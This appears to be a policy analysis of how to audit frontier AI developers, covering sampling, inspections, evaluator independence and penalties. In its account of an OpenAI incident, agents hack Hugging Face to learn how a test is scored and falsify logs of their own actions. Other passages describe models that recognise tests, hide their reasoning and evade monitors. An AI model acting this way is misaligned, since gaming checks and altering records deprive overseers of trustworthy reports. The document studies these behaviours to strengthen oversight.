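The best-documented inspection triggered by an incident took place at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

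OpenAI first planned to have the outside reviewers on its premises for two days. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days, partly to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They were looking for a way to pass anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

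In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. An auditor who relies on logs therefore needs to know that neither the developer's staff nor the model could have altered them.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. This excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The team also did not examine OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues established a good deal about what had happened, but their scope did not include confirming the claims in the report OpenAI was writing at the same time.

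OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the team quote 30 of them publicly, so the public version paraphrases some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

For one estimate, they drew 30 agents' transcripts at random and found that nine of the agents, or 30%, had received assignments that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. The plausible range for that share is about 15% to 49%. But their data covered only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. A random sample drawn from within an incident can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave outside it.

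METR has since argued for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would cover whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

### What companies do with the findings

In another exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

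The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks for responses across the whole field. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
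- Among the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly.

A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly would count as not responding, so 86% is an upper limit on how often companies failed to act adequately, and the true figure could be much lower. Companies have reason to keep fixes quiet because announcing one can draw attention to the weakness.

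Still, evaluators cannot check a fix they cannot see. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Similarly, Pakistan's tax authority detected plenty of unpaid tax through audits but collected little of it. The comparison is loose, since many of the AI findings concern hazards that no law prohibits. But a developer that sees most findings pass without visible consequences has little reason to fear the next evaluation.

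### True scores that mislead

An audit that checked only whether a reported score was accurate would miss some misleading claims. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the score. But that run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

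Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The standard setup is better for comparing models because each is tested under the same conditions. The adapted setup better shows what the model can do for someone who has worked out how to use it, which is usually what matters for a dangerous ability. A developer would rather quote 100% when advertising its model, but would prefer to quote 70.3% if the test measured hacking and safeguards became compulsory at 80%.

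Developers can also pick among versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test several private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

The best of many scores is too high by chance alone. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will average about 20 points above the true level. If the test measured a dangerous ability, the developer would publish the lowest score instead, which would average about 20 points too low.

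The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended letting companies test models before release. The Astra result suggests one improvement since then, at least on this test, because the score was independently verified and the less flattering figure is also public. Developers' internal tests of dangerous abilities have no such public counterpart, so an auditor would need the full list of runs.

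### Surprise for the company, but not for the model

An unannounced inspection stops a firm from preparing, but an AI model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make the result misleading. The developer may not know that its model does this, whereas Volkswagen wrote its test-detecting software on purpose.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied who a model seemed to be talking to while keeping the task the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

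The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a wider decline in what evaluators can learn from models' written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute instructed models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The models showed these abilities on request, so the results do not establish that models hide things from auditors unprompted, but they make that harder to rule out. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

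Kovařík, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that evaluators should account for the possibility that models understand their situation and reason strategically. They recommend using game theory to examine safety arguments that rest on test results. In the inspection game described earlier, the developer decided whether to lie. If the paper is right, the game may need to include the model as another player, one that fines do not affect.

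Keeping a test unannounced may not improve the chance of detecting a dangerous ability if the model recognises the test. Suppose a test would reveal the ability half the time if the model behaved normally. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and doesn't show the ability in those, the chance of detection falls from 50% to 5%, regardless of how the auditor chose the date.

One response is to examine ordinary use instead of tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt is unconvinced by random samples of real interactions because they do not reveal new problems before they happen. A random sample of past conversations could measure how often a known kind of misbehaviour occurs, but it would be a poor way to find out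 whether a model could help with a biological attack, since few or none of the sampled users will have tried.

### Why the cases give no noncompliance rate

METR has also done more routine checks. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary, unpaid assessment based mainly on information from the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight.

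These checks and the two larger investigations had different starting points:

| Subject | What led to the check | What the evaluators worked from | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | An incident | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, six days on site | Could redact non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | A coming release | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit |
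| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The company's report | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | An agreement with the company | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

None of these checks began by choosing companies, models or claims at random. Neither did METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body which the company set up, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review would also have been made at the Trust's discretion rather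 than through random selection.

METR found fault with both of the Anthropic sections on automated research that it reviewed, but two sections are too few to show that the fault rate is 100%. Even if they had been chosen at random, a true rate as low as about 22% would still have a 5% chance of producing two faults out of two. Because they were not chosen at random, the findings provide almost no evidence about the sections that nobody reviewed, and less about other companies.

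The Belfer figures are no better for this purpose. Adverse findings make up 19% of the 1,120, but evaluators choose topics where they expect problems, may publish several findings about one model, and may not publish dull results. Most importantly, an adverse finding need not contradict anything the developer said. If a company accurately reports that its model has a dangerous ability and an evaluator confirms it, the finding is adverse even though the company's claim was true.

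Because companies choose whether to admit outside evaluators, the record also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic appears in it repeatedly, partly because it gave evaluators access. A company that never gives access will have no documented faults of this kind, so counting faults would make the more open company look less honest.

A random sample would need a list of claims to draw from and a rule for deciding which are false, and neither exists yet. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. The two Anthropic sections illustrate the difficulty. The conclusion in the February section was probably right but the evidence for it was inadequate, and the sentence in the August section was defensible but gave too reassuring an impression. Two careful auditors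 could disagree about whether to count either as false, so the measured rate of false claims would depend on the auditor.

### The dispute over evaluators' independence

The value of these findings depends on whether the evaluators were free to report bad news. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators a place inside AI companies, with access similar to employees', and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October the company announced that it had started to give METR such access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

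Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. The comparison between METR and bank supervisors is also weak, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

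Working inside a company may make such ties closer. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point about auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks, but he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give auditors that access without risking capture. According to Bot Mutiny, one METR team member on the Anthropic assessment had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

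METR's record is evidence against the simplest version of the charge of capture. It publicly said that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the August report had understated an important figure, and it disclosed the redactions prominently. A captured evaluator could easily have avoided all three. But readers cannot tell from published criticism what an evaluator softened or left out. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They also used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to pay for experiments, though not for their time.

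Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because METR still depends on companies for access. It has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This limit is useful, but Anthropic decides what counts as proprietary, and outsiders cannot see whether it applied the rule fairly.

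Auditors paid by the developers they assess have a conflict of interest, which Gujarat reduced for its auditors by paying them from a central pool. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose money if they assess the risk too generously. This would give insurers a strong reason to look closely at likely, moderate losses, but it would work less well for catastrophes because the policy limit caps an insurer's loss.

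A legal right of access would stop a developer from punishing a critical auditor by withholding documents. Illinois will give auditors this right from 2028, but a developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can still hire a different auditor the following year.

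## Calculations for AI: what to inspect when there are few developers

Unlike taxpayers, the leading AI developers are few enough for auditors to visit all of them every year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. At that price, auditing all six companies in the White House accord would cost at least $6 million a year. Choosing only three of them by lottery would save at least $3 million, but the other three would not be audited that year.

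Expert time is scarcer than money. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine four broad questions about whether models try to undermine human control, or six person-months per question. At that rate, checking all 60 claims in the system card from the earlier example would take 30 person-years.

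The auditor therefore still has to choose, but among things inside each company. It can draw several of them by lot.

| What the auditor draws | The list it draws from | What a draw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every checkable statement in the system card | A score that a new test does not reproduce |
| Test runs | Every run that staff started, including failed ones | Selective reporting |
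| Model versions | Every version, including those only staff use | A version more dangerous than the one the company tested |
| Logs | Every stored transcript | Grading errors and altered records |
| Dates | Every working day | Safeguards that lapse between scheduled visits |

### A complete list

A lottery needs a complete list to draw from, which internal auditors call the "audit universe". In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make building this list a separate step before the audit plan.

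For an AI developer, the list has to include tests left out of the system card, as well as early and internal versions of each model. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

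Each claim must also be precise enough that a test could show it to be false. An auditor can rerun the test behind "Version 7 broke into 12 of 40 practice networks, with one attempt and one hour for each," but "Our model poses little cyber risk" doesn't specify a test to rerun.

A draw that neither side can steer might work like this:

1. The company's systems record every test run and model version automatically, in a log that staff cannot edit.
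2. The developer gives the auditor the complete list before anyone knows which items the auditor will draw.
3. The auditor makes the draw with a random number that someone else publishes later, such as the result of a national lottery.
4. The developer hands over the files for those items at once, and the auditor counts a missing file as a failure.

Without the last rule, a developer could get rid of files that look bad. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors hold refused access against a company unless it has an adequate reason.

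No sample can include a model that is missing from the list, so the auditor has to look for signs of it elsewhere. The most promising place to look is the company's use of computing power, an approach Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting.

Suppose a company's chips could have run for 500 million hours last year, and the listed training runs, experiments and customer requests account for 400 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the other 100 million hours could have supplied about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is enough to train a hidden model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although the chips may simply have been idle. If only 10 million hours were unexplained, a hidden training run could have used at most about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

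This accounting limits how much the list can omit, but even a small omission can matter, because retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing power than building it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that the accounting is technically difficult, and that less intensive audits will probably have to rely on unverified figures from the company.

### Twenty checks on one developer

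In the following hypothetical example, a developer makes many claims, 10% of them false, and an auditor has time to rerun the tests behind 20 of them. The detection power is 0.5. A rerun of a randomly chosen claim therefore exposes a false one with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance that 20 reruns expose at least one is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.*

The auditor also has a trigger, and 30% of the claims it flags are false. If the auditor uses all 20 reruns on flagged claims, the chance of exposing at least one false claim rises to 1 − 0.85²⁰ = 0.96. But if the developer knows the trigger and keeps every flagged claim true, those reruns will expose no false claims.

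| Programme | Developer does not know the trigger | Developer avoids the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20 targeted | 0.96 | 0 |
| 15 targeted, 5 random | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 10 targeted, 10 random | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The best programme depends on how likely the developer is to know and avoid the trigger. Of these four, pure targeting is best only if that probability is below about 11%, the even split is best between about 22% and 50%, and the purely random programme is best above 50%. An auditor can only guess the probability. But Chilean fish vendors learned their inspectors' habits in less than a month, so an auditor who uses the same trigger every year should expect the developer to work it out.

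The table assumes that each rerun has an independent 50% chance of detecting a false claim, but reruns may fail for the same reason. If the auditor's method is equally likely to work on all of this developer's false claims or on none of them, no programme can raise the chance of detection above 0.50, and 20 random reruns reach only 0.44. The auditor would then gain more from using a second method on some of the claims than from choosing better which claims to rerun.

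### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated cost | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on one or more systems and reproduce a sample of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, and problems outside the sample |
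| AAL-3, high | Stay for years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitor continuously, inspect without notice and use several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The rerun samples at AAL-2 are the closest match to the 20 checks in the example. They can expose a company that publishes only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors at this level assume the parts they sample are representative, but their description of the level does not specify how to draw the sample. The assumption would be justified if the sample were drawn at random rather than suggested by the company.

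Random selection would also help with a problem they call portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treat it as typical. A developer may have a tightly controlled public chatbot and an internal version with more permissions and fewer safeguards. If both are on the list, a lottery can pick either.

At AAL-4, auditors make regular unannounced inspections and visit facilities at short notice. Employees can earn bounties for disclosing computing power the company has not accounted for, which can help auditors learn about models that are not on the list. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged that it was not yet feasible but might become so in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced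 AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

How often inspectors check something should depend on how quickly it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents when they happen, and using software to monitor settings that can change daily. Gomez and colleagues mention that major models have come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit alone could miss two or three releases.

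A public release is a good trigger because a developer cannot hide it. Updates are harder to use as triggers, since a company could describe a large change as a small one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new review.

### Testing whether staff understand their own work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose auditing people instead of models. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code, and worry that staff approve work they do not understand.

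In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The staff cannot use AI to produce their answers. They pass if together they understand all the important aspects of the research. They don't have to explain model behaviour that no one in the field can explain.

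The selection rule combines targeted and random selection. Auditors may choose work because it is important or new, because it comes from a part of the company that has not been audited recently, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it properly. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose a portion by simple or stratified random sampling, and to report those results separately so that trends are meaningful.

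Auditors can drop a targeted case after reading the files if they record the reason, but they must audit every case from the random draw. Auditing every random case protects the sample from gaps like those that busy local teams left in Britain's random tax audits.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If staff would fail on 25% of the company's research, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that an audit recognises every failure. If audits recognise only half, a true failure rate of 10% produces findings at a rate of 5%, and the number of audits needed for a 90% chance rises from 22 to 45. For rare failures, they therefore rely on warning signs to find problems early.

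One possible warning sign is that people rarely comment on each other's code. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, code written with AI received 36% as many human comments per thousand lines as code overall had in early 2024. Code with no detected AI use received 46% as many. A team with very few comments might be a good target for inspection, but it could easily add empty comments once it knew that auditors were counting. Bodkin and colleagues also warn that stable figures do not prove understanding.

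Surprise matters here too, because staff who had notice could study their own project beforehand. The auditors therefore prepare without telling them, then schedule the meeting too soon for them to catch up. The proposal has not been tried in practice, and its grading rules are untested. A secret project could also escape inspection, though Bodkin and colleagues expect a company's own tracking of computing power to make a large one hard to hide.

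### Evaluators who stay in the building

Resident evaluators, whom AI companies call embedded evaluators, work inside a developer for months instead of visiting. Under Dario Amodei's September proposal, which Gyges quotes, these evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished products.

In November, Amodei (2026) made them one of five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing progress at the frontier. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled but could advance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

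Residents are better placed than visiting auditors to hear about a model missing from the official list, and they can request logs on any day, so the company has no date to prepare for. But there are very few of them. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Even with wide access, a small team will see only a little of what a large company does, so somebody has to decide where it looks.

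The subjects are narrower at OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that have agreed to join a pilot. Apollo Research has its four questions, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within that run.

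Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access.

Choosing the largest run is a form of targeting by size. It is a sensible start, but the results will not show how models behave in smaller runs. Within the large run, METR can sample training records and model versions, drawing some at random to estimate how often a known kind of misbehaviour occurred there.

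The pilot also limits what evaluators can do with tips. Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Evaluators can still use a tip as a trigger for checking specific records.

Random selection could reduce the risk that resident evaluators become too friendly with the developers hosting them. An evaluator who picks every case can avoid a friend's project without anyone outside knowing. If a lottery picks some of the cases, a supervisor can compare the draw with the list of completed checks and ask about any that are missing.

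### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes even wider access for verifying an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors from both countries would work inside the leading companies and their data centres. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything.

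The inspectors would first check whether the computing jobs that use the most power are for forbidden research. A company could avoid this trigger too, by splitting a forbidden experiment into small jobs. Suppose it runs 1,000 jobs a week, inspectors examine the ten largest, and the company splits the experiment into 20 small jobs. If the inspectors also examine 50 of the other 990 jobs at random, they have about a 65% chance of drawing at least one of the 20, compared with 5% if the experiment were a single job in that group. Splitting the work therefore makes random inspection more likely to find it, provided that inspectors can recognise a fragment of the experiment.

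To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers suggests comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This extends compute accounting from one company to a whole country. AI Frontiers is optimistic about how hard cheating would be and doesn't estimate how likely these checks are to catch it. The proposal also requires companies to show their secrets to a rival state. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal those secrets, but this may not persuade the companies.

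### When a lie is worth more than the fine

No way of choosing claims will deter lying if the penalty is too small. Suppose a false claim is worth $100 million to a developer and the fine is $3 million, the most that Illinois and New York can charge for a repeat violation. By the deterrence condition, audit rate times detection power must be at least

*100 / (100 + 3) = 0.97.*

An auditor that detects half of the false claims it examines cannot reach this detection rate even by examining every claim. If it examines 20 of 200 claims at random, a single false claim has a 5% chance of exposure, and deterring it would take a penalty of $1.9 billion.

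Delaying a release could be a large enough penalty. If the $100 million comes from releasing a model two months early, each month is worth about $50 million. A regulator that detects the lie could hold the model back until six months after an honest company would have released it. This would cost the developer about $300 million and lower the required chance of getting caught to 25%. An auditor with a detection power of 0.5 would then need to examine half of the claims that are this tempting to lie about. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could have a similar effect.

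Bodkin and colleagues propose sanctions of this kind. When a team fails a comprehension audit, the company would pause any release that depends on that team's work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, or one that affects a critical system, the company would withdraw the affected releases and suspend the unit's authority to make new ones.

Two further rules close gaps that have weakened other audit programmes. A team that misses its meeting deadline faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until the meeting takes place, so it cannot skip the audit and pay a fine instead. The restrictions also stay in force during an appeal, so a team cannot delay them by disputing a finding, as happened with payments in Pakistan.

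False alarms do more harm when sanctions are heavy. If each of 20 checks has a 1% chance of wrongly finding fault with a true claim, an honest developer has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each finding would reduce this to about 0.2%, but would also miss some real faults. The extra test is probably worth it if the sanction is a pause that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

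Someone also has to impose the sanction. Bodkin and colleagues make the company's engineering and research leaders responsible for enforcing the limits, while auditors monitor whether they do. Those leaders will face pressure to make an exception when a competitor is about to release a model. A legal requirement would be more credible, particularly if it set the length of the pause in advance.

### Whether random checks waste experts

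An auditor with few qualified people can still make a small share of its reruns random without losing many detections. In the example with 20 checks, a random rerun exposes a false claim one time in 20, and a targeted one about one time in seven. If the developer does not know the trigger, replacing five of the 20 targeted reruns with random ones lowers the expected number of false claims found from 3 to 2.5. The random reruns give the auditor some chance of catching a developer who does know the trigger, and they provide evidence about claims that the trigger never flags.

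Many checks do not need a rare specialist. Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits into three kinds:

- Audits of a model's behaviour need AI safety specialists, and their results go out of date fastest.
- Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls, mostly need ordinary IT and security skills.
- Audits of governance can use established methods and stay valid for longest.

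General auditors could therefore check access records and release approvals chosen by lottery, while specialists concentrate on dangerous abilities. A computer can also do most of the work of rerunning a stored test. An expert needs to look closely only if the new result differs from the published one or there is reason to think the test itself is weak.

The objection is more convincing for a very small audit. If an auditor has time for only five checks, five targeted checks have a 56% chance of finding something in the example, while a single random check has a 5% chance. Such an auditor may do better to target all five, keep the trigger secret and change it every year.

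The shortage may also ease. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They roughly estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, though they did not measure how well the existing regimes work. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, because the potential harm is severe, the information is sensitive and the claims are costly to verify. A staff of that size could easily carry out some random checks at each company.

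### One false claim that could be catastrophic

A low average error rate can hide a serious error. Suppose a developer makes 199 true claims about fairly minor matters and one false claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The noncompliance rate is only 0.5%, and 20 random checks with a detection power of 0.5 have a 5% chance of exposing the false claim.

The auditor should check claims like this one every time. It could test the ten claims whose failure would do the most harm, plus ten drawn at random from the remaining 190. This would raise the chance of exposing the false claim about weapons from 5% to 50%. After that, only better detection will raise it further. A second method that also works half the time, and fails for unrelated reasons, would raise the chance to 75%. For the most dangerous abilities, experts' time is therefore better spent on stronger tests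 than on a larger sample.

The developer will know which ten claims the auditor always tests, but this does less harm than revealing an ordinary trigger, because a company that needs to hide its model's ability to help with biological weapons cannot do so by lying about something else. The company could still prepare the model for the test, so the auditor should keep the test's content secret and change it often.

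The error rate among ordinary claims also provides some evidence about the critical ones. If the same staff produce both with the same methods, and a random sample suggests that 10% of claims are false, the chance that all ten critical claims are true is about 35%. With an error rate of 1%, it is about 90%. This inference is less reliable if the company takes more care over its critical claims, or has more reason to lie about them. Even so, an auditor who finds many careless errors in the random sample has good reason to test the critical claims again.
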